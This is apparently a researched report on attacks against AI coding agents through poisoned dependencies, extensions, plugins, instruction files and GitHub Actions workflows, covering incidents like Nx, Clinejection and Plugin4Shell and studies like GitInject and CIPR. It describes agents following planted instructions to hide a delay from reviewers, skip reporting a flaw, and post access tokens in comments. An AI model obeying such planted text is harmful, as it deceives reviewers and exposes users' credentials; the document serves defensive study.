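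These measures protect users from another attack through Nx, but not from an attack through their other dependencies. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) lists Nx among three incidents that together compromised more than 500 npm packages. Kurmi recommends that users wait before adopting a new version, because most such attacks are discovered within 24 hours of the malicious release. StepSecurity, the company that published Kurmi's analysis, offers a check that by default rejects any package version less than two days old. A two-day delay would have blocked all the malicious Nx versions. It would be especially useful for an agent that installs the newest version of any missing package, though it also delays urgent security fixes.

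### A dependency that rewrites the instruction file

The Nx malware sent instructions directly to an agent. A malicious package can also change what the agent reads, which takes effect when the developer starts the agent as usual.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* demonstrates this with Codex. NVIDIA's red team, which tests systems by attacking them, wrote a small program in Go and a malicious library for it to use. They ran Codex in an isolated environment with no internet access and asked it to change the program's greeting. When the build step ran the library, it checked whether it was inside a Codex environment and, if so, wrote a new AGENTS.md file. The library did nothing unusual on an ordinary developer's machine, so a person testing it there would not have noticed the attack.

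Codex followed the instructions in the new file. It added a five-minute delay to the start of the program and left the delay out of its description of the change. It also added a code comment with an instruction for AI tools not to mention the delay, and the model that summarised the pull request followed it. A reviewer who relied on the summary would have approved the change without knowing about the delay.

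A reviewer who read the code would have had a good chance of noticing the alteration. The delay was in plain view, and the altered program that NVIDIA published still had the old greeting. Because the demonstration used one small program and an obvious alteration, it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would get past a careful reviewer.

NVIDIA reported the problem to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked how much risk this added, given that a malicious dependency can already run code. On 19 August it concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the risk and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment but maintains that agents add a new dimension to an existing problem.

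OpenAI has a strong argument, because a library that can write an instruction file can usually alter the source code too. But the agent gives the attacker some advantages. It can fit a change to code the attacker has never seen, and it presents the change as its own work, with a plausible explanation. The library also couldn't send anything out of the isolated environment, which had no internet access, whereas the agent's changes were supposed to leave as a pull request.

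NVIDIA recommends pinning dependencies to exact versions, scanning them for malware and raising an alert when a file changes unexpectedly. It also recommends limiting what agents can read and write, especially instruction files. In this case the library wrote the instruction file, so a rule that applied only to the agent's editing tools would not have stopped it. Write restrictions have to cover every program in the environment, including the build.

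### Malicious code that is not in the repository

0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI systems, demonstrated in 2026 that a repository can be dangerous even if it contains no malicious code. In the demonstration, the project's setup produced an error, and the agent fetched malicious code from elsewhere while fixing the error.

Scanning such a repository doesn't help, because it contains no malware. A trust prompt doesn't help much either, since the developer can inspect every file and reasonably conclude that the folder is harmless. The agent's behaviour also looks normal, because fetching a missing component is a common way to fix a failed setup. The agent's mistake is to treat the error as a neutral fact about the machine, when whoever wrote the setup steps can influence which errors occur and which repair seems obvious. Any check therefore has to cover what the agent downloads and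 runs during the repair, as well as the original files.

Attackers can also explicitly instruct an agent to install a package. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports a case that Forever Security published on 22 October 2026. Someone had placed a text file with instructions in a Downloads folder to try to make Codex install a malicious package. Here the instruction file was meant to bring in the package, whereas NVIDIA's library planted an instruction file. A defence that examines only packages or only instructions leaves one of these routes open.

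### The altered Amazon Q extension

Developers often use an agent through an editor extension, which runs on their machine and can be updated by the editor in the background. If an attacker alters the extension, all of the developer's projects are exposed, even trustworthy ones.

In July 2025 an attacker got a malicious prompt into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant for VS Code. The prompt directed the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon replaced the release and said that a syntax error had prevented the attacker's addition from running.

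The attacker had written instructions for an agent to carry out the destruction with its own tools. Kurmi compares this with the Nx malware, which appeared a month later and also used agents already on the victim's machine. Reviewers who look for malicious code can miss such instructions, because they are a paragraph of English in a product that normally contains prompts.

### The backdoored Claude Code extension

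On 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace distributed malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. Anthropic had not published them. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, from 13 November, describes how the attacker distributed them.

The attack began at Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for Cursor. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to stored records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, that Cursor was allowed to use for training. Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker used it to copy the records. A few contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used these to get into some of the online services that Cursor's staff used, and found old source code, customer support conversations and more credentials there. One stolen credential let the attacker into the marketplace's cache, which holds the copies of extensions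 that users download.

Coding agents read configuration files and command output, so their session records can easily contain passwords and keys. In this case, a few credentials from old records that Cursor kept for training models were enough to help an attacker reach the software that developers were installing a year later. Cursor says the incident exposed session records for fewer than 0.05% of users who had not turned on its Privacy Mode, and service credentials for less than 0.01% of customers.

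The attacker changed only the copies in the cache. Cursor's marketplace takes its extensions from Open VSX, a public registry. A developer who examined Anthropic's release or the Open VSX copy would have found no malware.

Cursor's *Security notice* reports that the exposure lasted roughly 11 hours, from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time. At most 5,000 users requested the affected versions in that period. The first notice listed only version 2.1.313, but the November account also lists 2.1.312, so a user who checked only the first notice could have missed an infection.

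The malicious extension tried to set up a permanent back door through SSH and did not try to steer the agent. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys that could log in, then tried to turn on the machine's SSH service and keep a connection open to the attacker's server. It also sent the attacker details about the machine, including the names of its environment variables but not their values.

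The back door did not work on most machines because turning on the SSH service requires administrator rights, which the extension rarely had. Cursor also mentions errors in the malicious code. But the attacker's key and background scripts remained on the machine, and uninstalling the extension did not necessarily remove them. Cursor therefore published clean-up scripts and advised users to replace any credentials the machine could access.

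Cursor deactivated the key it had given to Fireworks, replaced the credentials for its internal systems and rebuilt the marketplace. Where possible, it also restricted the network locations from which its credentials work, so a stolen credential is less useful elsewhere. In its account, Cursor does not explain whether the editor now compares each downloaded extension with the publisher's original. That comparison would address the failed assumption that a file in Cursor's cache was the one Anthropic had released.

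### Plugin4Shell and the pins that agents did not check

Agents also have their own plugins, which can bundle skills, hooks and tool servers. Developers find them through marketplaces, catalogues that list where to fetch each plugin, often the author's own repository. A marketplace can pin a plugin to one exact version, identified by a 40-character hash, to prevent the author from changing it after review.

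In September 2026, the company Air Security published details of Plugin4Shell, a flaw in this system that affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. In *Plugin4Shell*, Ana Maria Constantin (2026) explains that the agents requested the pinned version but never checked what they received. Git lets people give a branch, or line of development, a name that looks exactly like a version's hash. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could use such a name to make Git supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI fetched plugins slightly differently but had the same flaw.

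The repair is short. After fetching the plugin, the agent compares the version on the disk with the pin and stops if they differ.

Air Security calls the flaw "zero-click" because the attack requires no action from the victim. The attacker must, though, control the repository of a plugin listed in the victim's marketplace. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists a dishonest author, a stolen maintainer account and a repository that has changed hands as the likely routes to this control. Marketplaces use pins to guard against these situations, so the protection failed where people were relying on it. GitHub's documentation described pinned installations as unaffected by later changes to a repository's branches.

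Air Security told all four vendors in June. Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179 that month, and OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0, which Air Security verified in August. Google decided not to fix Gemini CLI because it is retiring the program. Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot by late September.

The vendors disclosed little of this. Digital Matters found no CVE number and no security advisory from any of them. OpenAI's changelog includes a check on plugin versions, but Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.179 omit the fix, so an administrator relying on them would have had no reason to treat the update as urgent. For all four agents, Digital Matters advises organisations to control who can add plugin sources and to know which repositories their pins refer to.

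A pin covers only the plugin's files, even when the agent checks it correctly. Red Hat (2026) points out that a plugin can register a tool server that runs on someone else's computer, and that the server's owner can change its answers at any time without changing the plugin. Reviewers don't see such a change because it never appears in a repository. A pin does fix a skill's text, but someone still has to judge whether the text is safe, and Red Hat knows of no automated defence against a malicious instruction in an otherwise legitimate skill.

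## What changes when the agent runs in a build pipeline?

Coding agents are now common in build pipelines. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub search in September 2026 found about 30,300 pipeline files that refer to Anthropic's component for running Claude Code, 2,200 for OpenAI's Codex component and 1,600 for Google's Gemini CLI component. In a pipeline, a stranger can often start the agent, and the agent works with the project's credentials.

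### A GitHub Actions run, step by step

GitHub Actions is GitHub's build pipeline service. A project's maintainers write workflows, which are files in the repository that specify what to run and when. Suppose a workflow has an agent review every pull request, and a stranger submits one from a fork, which is their own copy of the repository.

1. **Trigger.** Each workflow names the events that start it, such as a new issue, a comment, a pull request or a time of day. The stranger's pull request is one of these events, so GitHub starts a run. Nobody at the project has to do anything, unless the maintainers have chosen to approve outsiders' runs first.

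2. **Runner.** GitHub gives each job in the workflow to a runner, the machine on which the job executes. A job consists of steps. A step either runs commands or uses an action, a reusable component that often comes from someone outside the project. Most pipeline agents come as actions.

3. **Token and secrets.** The job receives an access token for the repository. The workflow can also pass it secrets that the maintainers have stored with GitHub, such as a credential for publishing packages. With the ordinary pull request trigger, a job that starts from a fork gets no secrets. With the pull_request_target trigger, it runs with the main project's token, secrets and cache access, as GitHub (2026) warns.

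4. **Checkout.** An action copies the code to the runner. For a pull request, this is normally the project as it would look after merging the stranger's changes, so the stranger's files are on the runner before any maintainer has accepted them. By default, the checkout action also leaves the access token on the runner's disk so that later steps can use Git.

5. **Cache.** To save time, the job can restore files that an earlier run stored, usually downloaded dependencies. It can also store files for later runs.

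6. **Agent.** The agent receives a prompt from the maintainers, often with the pull request's title and description inserted. It reads the changed files, may run commands, and posts its review using the job's token.

The stranger's text can therefore reach the model through the prompt, and the stranger's files through the checkout. No developer watches the run, and Claude Code does not ask whether to trust the files. The maintainers decide in advance which tools the agent may use. They might read the finished review, but only after the agent has acted.

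The agent also gives maintainers a reason to choose the riskier trigger, because it needs a secret key to use its model and GitHub withholds such secrets from ordinary fork jobs.

Build pipelines commonly had too many permissions long before they ran AI agents. Koishybayev and colleagues studied 2.7 million workflow files in 2022 and found that excessive permissions, triggers open to untrusted users and dependence on third-party actions were widespread, according to Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*. The Nx attack in 2025 exploited this kind of weakness, and GitHub's March 2026 roadmap still listed credentials with excessive permissions as a common feature of recent attacks.

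### Agentic workflow injection

Nx's vulnerable job inserted a pull request's title into a command. Wang and colleagues studied workflows that insert such text into a prompt, and call the resulting flaw agentic workflow injection. The attacker doesn't have to write valid code, because the text only needs to influence a model.

Prompt injection in a build pipeline can take two forms. In prompt-to-agent injection, the planted text steers an agent that has tools, and the agent does the damage itself, for example by editing a file. In prompt-to-script injection, the model may have no tools, but a later script in the workflow acts on the model's answer as if a maintainer had written it.

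OpenAI's repository for Codex had both problems. When someone opened an issue, a workflow gave the title and text to Codex and asked it to choose labels. The action has a setting that limits who can start the agent, but in this workflow it was set to allow everyone. A second job read Codex's answer and applied the labels. An attacker could therefore try to make Codex misuse its tools, or try to influence the answer that the second job would carry out.

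Wang and colleagues first examined 1,033 actions that looked AI-related, but 301 turned out not to use a language model. Of the 1,033, 453 accepted a prompt from the workflow and 371 returned a model's output to it. Only 21, about 3% of those that used a language model, let the workflow's author control who could start them. The researchers extracted these properties with a language model, which agreed with human reviewers on 95.9% of the fields in a sample of 100 actions.

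The researchers then collected 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories and wrote a program, TaintAWI, that traces outsiders' text through prompts, model outputs and scripts. It found 881 workflows with a path from such text to an agent or to a script that could change something. In 362 of them, an effective check on who had started the workflow blocked the path. TaintAWI reported the other 519. The researchers checked each one by hand and confirmed that 496 were exploitable. Other people had already reported 153 of these, which were still unfixed, and the remaining 343 were new.

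The 496 cases show that an attack was possible, but they don't measure how often a model would follow the planted text. Their severity varies. In 391 cases an attacker could influence a change on GitHub, which may be as minor as a wrong label, and 307 involved running commands or tools. TaintAWI also missed some vulnerable workflows. The researchers checked 400 alerts that only other scanners had raised and found 13 real cases.

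Most of the confirmed cases, 393, used GitHub's ai-inference action, which sends a prompt to a model and returns its answer. Only 795 of the collected workflows used this action. Claude Code's action appeared in 5,212 workflows but accounted for only 13 cases. Much of the difference is probably because users without write access can't start Claude Code's action unless the workflow's author allows it, whereas the ai-inference action has no such restriction. Of the 362 protected workflows, 335 relied at least partly on a check in the action, and the other 27 relied solely on one that the workflow's author had added.

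### How maintainers responded

Wang and colleagues prioritized 187 new cases in repositories that showed signs of use. The repositories for 102 of them had no private channel for reporting a vulnerability, so the researchers withheld the details and asked the maintainers to provide one. They formally reported the other 85 and had received 26 responses when they published in May 2026. Maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases, and OpenAI and Google had acknowledged the other two. Google's case, which it has since fixed, was in the official example workflow for Gemini CLI that it wrote for other projects to use.

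Many of the vulnerable workflows included an instruction to ignore prompt injection. Wang and colleagues do not count this as a protection, because the same model reads both the warning and the attack. They recommend letting only trusted people start the agent, or having a maintainer approve each run. For tasks open to the public, such as issue sorting, they suggest putting only the issue's number in the prompt and letting the agent fetch the text with a restricted command. The agent still reads the stranger's text, but no longer as part of the maintainers' instructions. Scripts that run after the agent should accept only expected answers from it, such as labels from a fixed list.

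### Testing attacks on real pipelines

Isbarov and colleagues tested what agents do when an attacker targets such workflows. They published their framework, GitInject, in June 2026 and later revised it. For each test, GitInject creates a real GitHub repository, starts a real workflow with an attack in it, inspects the result and deletes the repository.

Researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, the maker of an open-source coding agent. Not every attack applied to every workflow, so they tried 23 combinations, of which 15 succeeded with at least one model. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. The researchers used the providers' published workflows, except that they gave Google's the pull_request_target trigger, an option that Google documents with a security warning.

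Whether a malicious request succeeded often depended on where it appeared. When the researchers put attacks in the description of a pull request or issue, six of the nine models refused every attempt to steal information or manipulate a review. When the attacks were in an instruction file that the pull request added, seven of the nine complied. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both of the file attacks they faced, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the test, followed both.

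### Why an unmerged instruction file outranked its description

The difference comes from how the harness loads the two texts. The checkout places the stranger's instruction file on the runner, and the harness loads it as it would on a developer's machine. The pull request description reaches the model as part of the material to review.

Anthropic's action went further by instructing the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md. The model had no information showing that the file came from the person whose work it was reviewing. Training models to distrust descriptions doesn't solve this problem, because the harness has already presented the file as trustworthy.

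The formal priority of the text doesn't fully explain the results. Codex gives AGENTS.md the same role as the user's request, yet GPT-5 followed both attacks when they were in the file and refused both when they were in the description. Whether a text is presented as project guidance seems to matter too.

In one attack, a pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw and a CLAUDE.md file that told Claude, the reviewer, to leave that kind of flaw to another team. Claude did not report the flaw, though it did when the file was absent. Another attack made agents publish the pipeline job's access token in a review comment.

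The researchers also had a model reword two of the attacks ten times each and tested them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every version worked when placed in the file, but none did when placed in the description. On GitLab and Hugging Face, two other project-hosting platforms, the file attacks on Claude Code succeeded in all five runs. On Hugging Face, token theft also worked through the description every time, so a model that resists an attack on one platform may not resist it on another.

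Each result rests on only five runs, so the true success rate could be as low as 57% where all five succeeded and as high as 43% where none did. The researchers reported the attacks to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before publishing them, so some may no longer work.

### Why simulators missed most of the attacks

Researchers often study prompt injection in simulators, which return made-up results for an agent's tool calls. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators with live runs on GitHub, using the same 69 test cases. Fourteen of the cases succeeded on GitHub. AgentDojo predicted that 10 of those 14 would fail, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted that all 14 would.

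The simulators can miss attacks that would work on GitHub, mainly because they do not reproduce what is on a real runner. If an agent on GitHub follows an instruction to look for the access token, it can find the copy that the checkout action left on the disk. In a simulator, the same search finds nothing, so the attack counts as a failure.

The simulators also lack some of a real pipeline's defences. AgentDojo predicted success for 8 of the 55 attacks that failed in reality. InjecAgent and ToolEmu matched the live results slightly more often than AgentDojo (79.7% against 73.9%), but only because they predicted that every attack would fail and most did.

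The 71.4% figure depends heavily on the choice of tests. Six of the ten tasks behind the comparison relied on files or settings that exist only on a real runner, which the simulators were not designed to reproduce. The result shows that the simulators are a poor way to assess pipeline security, but it provides little evidence of how well they measure prompt injection elsewhere.

Live tests can also rule out attacks that look convincing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested planting instructions in a test's error message, where an agent that repairs failed builds would read them. When the researchers tried this from the repository owner's account, the agent moved a release label to unreviewed code in all five runs. When they tried it from an outsider's fork, the workflow never started, because in such cases GitHub leaves out information that the workflow checks for.

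### What each countermeasure costs

Isbarov and colleagues tested several defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also gave the protected agents five ordinary review tasks, to see how much usefulness each defence cost:

| Countermeasure | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that succeeded (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Leave no access token on disk after checkout | 5 | 6 |
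| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 4 | 3 |
| Combine the three measures above | 4 | 2 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 |
| Combine the first three measures and run only for trusted authors | 3 | 0 |

With only five tasks and nine attacks, small differences between the rows mean little.

The token setting is the easiest to recommend because it takes one line, `persist-credentials: false`, and had no downside in the tests. The researchers advise using it in every repository that runs the checkout action, with or without an agent. But it protects only that token, so an attacker may still be able to steal other secrets, such as the key for the agent's model.

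Restricting the agent's tools blocked the tested thefts that depended on shell commands, but it also stopped the agent from doing the one ordinary task that needed a shell. The restriction does little to protect the integrity of a review, because an agent can overlook a flaw without using a shell.

Removing Markdown files gets rid of the stranger's instruction files, but also any documentation the agent should review. It may also leave other attack routes open, because Gemini CLI can load custom commands from another type of file and Anthropic's action supports custom tools written in Python or TypeScript. The researchers did not test these routes. A broader rule would exclude every file that can configure the agent, but maintainers would have to update it as vendors add new types of configuration file.

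An agent that can only advise cannot merge a malicious change by itself. But all nine attacks still achieved their original aims, which included producing misleading reviews that a maintainer might rely on.

The filter for trusted authors stopped all nine attacks because they came from outsiders. It wouldn't stop a malicious instruction file that a maintainer had already merged, and it denies outside contributors the automated review. Manual approval of each run has a similar drawback, since the agent doesn't start until a maintainer approves the run, and it is then as exposed as before.

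The first three measures combined did not stop two attacks. One was a pull request description that manipulated the review, and the other was a very long description meant to run up the project's model bill. The long description cost about $1.11 per pull request when the agent complied and $0.32 when it refused.

### How Cline's issue agent could reach its release credentials

Cline is a coding agent that developers install as an editor extension or a command-line program. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude Code analysed and responded to new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start Claude Code by opening an issue, and it could run shell commands, according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026). The workflow put the issue's title directly into Claude Code's prompt.

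The maintainers had limited the job's permissions. Adnan Khan points out in *Clinejection* (2026) that the job's token could read the repository and write to issues, and that its only directly exposed secret was the key for Claude. The publishing credentials belonged to a separate workflow that released a test version every night.

But the two workflows shared a cache and, as Willison notes, used the same name for their stored dependencies. An attacker who controlled the issue job could plant altered dependencies under that name, and the nightly job would restore and run them with access to the publishing credentials. GitHub describes this kind of cache poisoning in the documentation for its code scanner.

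An attacker could replace legitimate files in a repository's cache even though GitHub doesn't allow a job to overwrite a cache entry. GitHub deletes old entries when the cache exceeds its size limit, so the attacker could fill the cache until GitHub deletes the legitimate files, then store replacements. Until November 2025, GitHub cleared the excess only once every 24 hours. It then began clearing it immediately, which made the attack much easier.

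Anyone with the credentials for Cline's nightly version could also publish the official one. The VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX tie their tokens to a publisher, and Cline used the same publisher for both versions of the extension. On npm, both versions of the command-line program belonged to the same package.

Cline had therefore trusted an issue title written by a stranger as part of a prompt, treated files from a low-privilege job as safe to use in a release, and assumed that credentials with different names had different permissions. Khan recommended removing the issue agent's shell and editing tools, not using caches in release builds, and publishing nightly versions under different names with their own credentials.

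### Khan's test and the unknown attacker

Khan, a security researcher, discovered the flaw in late December and reported it to Cline on 1 January 2026. Khan confirmed the prompt injection on a copy of the repository under another account, using a personal API key. Claude followed the planted instruction in every attempt. In a later statement in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Khan denies overtly testing Cline's own repository.

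Khan contacted Cline three more times and received only a ticket number. On 9 February, Khan published the findings, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes.

Someone else had already attacked the real repository. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reconstructs the events from archived GitHub activity. On 28 January (UTC), an account whose name imitated GitHub's automation forked Cline's repository. Twelve minutes later it opened an issue whose title closely resembled Khan's test. About five minutes after that, it closed the issue and retitled it "user error". Khan told Bargury that the account belonged to someone else and that the mirror had been public until recently. Bargury concludes that the attacker probably found the method by watching Khan's activity on GitHub.

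Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly release jobs failed in a way that Khan associates with cache poisoning, possibly carried out with a tool Khan had published. Khan calls the issue agent the most obvious way in, but the failed jobs alone don't prove that the attacker used the agent.

These dates matter for judging Khan's decision to publish. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) places the exploitation eight days after Khan's disclosure, when the unauthorised release appeared. But Bargury found the attack on the issue agent 12 days before the disclosure, so Khan's article can't have prompted that attack, although the public mirror may have.

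### The unauthorised release of 17 February

After the disclosure, Cline replaced its publishing credentials but deleted the wrong npm token, so the exposed one still worked. At 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February, someone used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to OSV's security advisory *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), this version added a post-install script that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project, and Cline found that the rest of the package was identical to the previous release.

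StepSecurity noticed that a user account had published the release manually and without provenance. Its monitoring had flagged the release 14 minutes after publication, but Cline took about eight hours to publish a corrected version. The package normally had around 90,000 downloads a week. According to Snyk, Cline has since moved its npm releases to trusted publishing.

The damage could have been much greater, because Cline's editor extension had more than 5 million installs and many users received updates automatically. On 10 February, an anonymous person had written to Khan claiming to hold working credentials for Open VSX as well as npm. Cline successfully replaced its extension credentials and found no unauthorised releases of the extension.

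It is unclear who published version 2.3.0. Bargury attributes the whole attack to the user of the account that opened the issue. That user had also tested New Relic's pipeline in a repository where security researchers were invited to look for flaws, and Bargury thinks the harmless change to Cline's package fits a demonstration better than a criminal campaign. But the GitHub records link the account to the issue, not to the npm upload three weeks later, so someone else may have used the stolen token.

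### What GitHub changed

In June 2026, GitHub tightened two of the defaults that had made such attacks possible. On 18 June, it released version 7 of its checkout action, which blocks common ways of fetching a stranger's unreviewed code in workflows triggered by pull_request_target.

Eight days later, GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that jobs running in the context of the main branch can no longer add to that branch's cache if people other than the project's collaborators can trigger them. These jobs can still read the cache. Cline's issue job appears to meet both conditions, so this rule would have prevented it from poisoning the nightly release. GitHub enforces the rule outside the model, so it works even when an agent follows a planted instruction.

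Neither change stops a review agent from loading an instruction file that arrives in an ordinary pull request. Maintainers still have to exclude such files or use an agent that ignores them until someone merges them.

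## How often do these attacks work, and how common are they?

To measure how often poisoning works, researchers plant attacks in experiments and report the success rate, which is the share of test runs in which the attack achieved its goal. To measure how common it is, they survey public repositories and count the attacks that other people have planted. A developer's risk depends on both numbers and on how much the agent can access when an attack works.

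### AIShellJack and the 84% figure

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest of the well-known success rates, 84%. The paper introduces AIShellJack, a program that tests coding agents with poisoned rule files. In these tests, Cursor and GitHub Copilot searched the disk for credentials and created new user accounts.

The researchers built 314 payloads from the Linux tests in Atomic Red Team, an open-source library of commands for checking whether security software detects an attack. The payloads covered 70 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and each described an action in neutral language, without words such as "steal". AIShellJack put each payload in a rule file from a popular public collection, opened a real project, asked the agent to refactor the code according to the rules, and recorded every command the agent ran.

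Cursor's Auto mode, which chooses the model itself, carried out between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks, depending on the project. On one TypeScript project, the rate varied with both the editor and the model. Cursor with Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 69.1% of the attacks, and Copilot with the same model carried out 52.2%. Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 41.1%.

Several choices in the design favoured the attacker. The researchers turned off all approval prompts, on the grounds that many developers do the same. They also counted an attack as successful if the agent ran only part of the expected command. They checked 339 results by hand and found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had run in full, so counting partial runs inflated the success rate only a little. They ran each test once.

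The wording of the payload mattered far more. In a smaller experiment with 20 of the payloads, between 15 and 19 worked when a heading presented the action as compulsory, and at most one worked without that heading. How the developer phrased the request hardly changed the result. The 84% figure therefore applies to one effective wording, and a less skilful attacker would have done much worse.

The researchers also ran 314 tests of attacks that do not need the terminal, and the agent wrote malicious code into a source file in 277 of them.

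These tests used Cursor 1.2.2 and Copilot in VS Code 1.102, with models that their developers have since replaced. The range of 41% to 84% in Liu and colleagues' 2026 article comes from the same tests.

### CIPR: the same poison, different requests

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) investigated how much the danger depends on what the developer asks for. Their August 2026 benchmark, CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos), uses 20 real GitHub projects written in Python, JavaScript, C or Java.

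In each project, the researchers planted a command that sent a system file to a server they controlled. They put it in a build configuration file when the task was to set up the project, and in a test file for the other tasks. The file contained the command itself in half of the runs and called a script elsewhere in the repository in the other half. The 1,920 runs combined four tasks with four ways of phrasing the request and three sets of additional guidance for the agent. The agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, worked without approval prompts. An attack counted as successful only if the data reached the server.

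| Task | Attacks that succeeded | Runs in which the agent gave a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Set up the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

AIShellJack planted instructions that the model had to follow, while CIPR planted code that the agent only had to run. A developer who ran the same tests by hand could also have triggered the attack. The 45.5% figure therefore measures how often an agent misses something that a person would also have had to catch, and the benchmark did not test people for comparison.

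Agents asked to run tests seem to treat the test files as tools to use rather than code to inspect. In one project, the agent inspected the configuration file during setup, found the suspicious command and warned the user before running anything. When asked to run the same project's tests, it ran the poisoned file and went on to repair test failures. Among runs without additional guidance in which the agent opened the poisoned file, the attack succeeded in 51.3% of test runs and 26.4% of setup runs, so the difference was not due to how often the agent opened the file.

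The rates were low for bug fixes and new features because the agent was more selective about what it ran and often did not execute the poisoned test. They do not show that the agent was more careful in those tasks, since it almost never gave a warning.

Very short, vague requests lowered the overall attack success rate from 25.8% to 20.5%. This is not a good reason to write vague requests, because the agent also completed fewer tasks. In one project, it ran two test commands instead of six and stopped before reaching the poisoned one.

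### Why security rules produced warnings but little protection

In one third of the CIPR runs, the agent had no additional guidance. In another third, it had ordinary productivity skills, and in the rest it had those skills plus security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code.

Adding the security rules to the skills raised the share of runs with a warning from 10.1% to 14.8%. The attack success rate fell from 25.5% to 22.3%, but this difference could be due to chance. Agents with no guidance had almost the same rate, 22.6%.

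Zhu and colleagues explain that the warning often came during or after the attack. If an agent notices a strange network request only after it has run the tests and read the output, it can tell the user, but the data has already been sent. A rule can prevent the theft only if the agent inspects the file before running it, and an agent asked directly to run the tests has little reason to do that.

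The detailed results fit this explanation. During setup, when the agent tends to read the configuration first, warnings rose from about 31% to 43% with the security rules in place, and successful attacks fell from about 26% to 19%. With 160 runs in each group, the fall in successful attacks could still be due to chance.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that the harness block execution when the model raises an alarm, and that a separate check examine configuration and test files before the agent runs them. Both measures move the decision to before the command starts.

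### Differences between agents

The researchers repeated the runs without additional guidance on other combinations of agent and model. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent.

| Agent and model | Set up | Run tests | Fix a bug | Add a feature | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 29.6% | 44.7% | 4.4% | 11.9% | 22.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 23.8% | 41.9% | 10.6% | 15.6% | 23.0% |
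| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 13.1% | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% | 12.2% | 4.6% | 1.9% | 6.6% |

Running tests was the most dangerous task in every row. GPT-5.4 was about three times as vulnerable in Codex as in OpenCode, so the harness matters a lot. The newer GPT-5.5 was no safer overall than GPT-5.4.

Claude Code had the lowest overall rate, but this may not be a sign of caution. The results record no completed tasks in its 610 runs, compared with 20.6% completed for OpenCode and 36.8% for Codex with GPT-5.4. An agent that cannot start a project's tests will not trigger a command hidden in them. Claude Code also gave warnings slightly less often than Codex with GPT-5.4, in 8.5% of runs against 10.5%. The completion figures are themselves uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives 64.3% for the same Codex runs. For these reasons, the table is more useful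 for identifying dangerous tasks than for choosing an agent.

### Where the planted text sits in a repository

A third experiment kept the request the same and varied the repository. In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (August 2026), Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues collected 100 open-source projects in ten programming languages, planted an instruction to run a harmless script, and asked the agent to explain the codebase. They tested only one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, and ran it in OpenCode.

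When the instruction was at the top of the README, the agent ran the script in about 35% of 1,261 sessions. The researchers split this rate into the chance that the agent opened the file and the chance that it then obeyed. It opened the README in roughly nine out of ten sessions whatever the project looked like, so most of the variation came from how often it then obeyed.

Projects with simple structures were the most vulnerable. The attack succeeded in 44.0% of sessions on projects with most of their code in a few files, and in 26.5% on those divided into many connected parts. Day and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce their risk by making their code more modular. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they compared different projects without restructuring any of them. The projects also differed in programming language, and the success rate ranged from 22% for Java to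 50% for Ruby.

In ten of the projects, the researchers moved the instruction into source files at different folder depths. The attack succeeded 38% of the time at two folders down, 24% at three and 8.5% at four, largely because the agent opened fewer of the deeper files.

The researchers also added an instruction file telling the agent not to run scripts it found in the repository, which lowered the attack's success rate from 25.7% to 10.2%, with 1,000 sessions in each condition. The contrast with CIPR probably comes from the task. The agent could explain a codebase without running anything, whereas in CIPR the developer had often asked for the action that triggered the attack. Day and colleagues regard such a rule as a weak layer of defence, since attackers can get around it by rewording their instruction.

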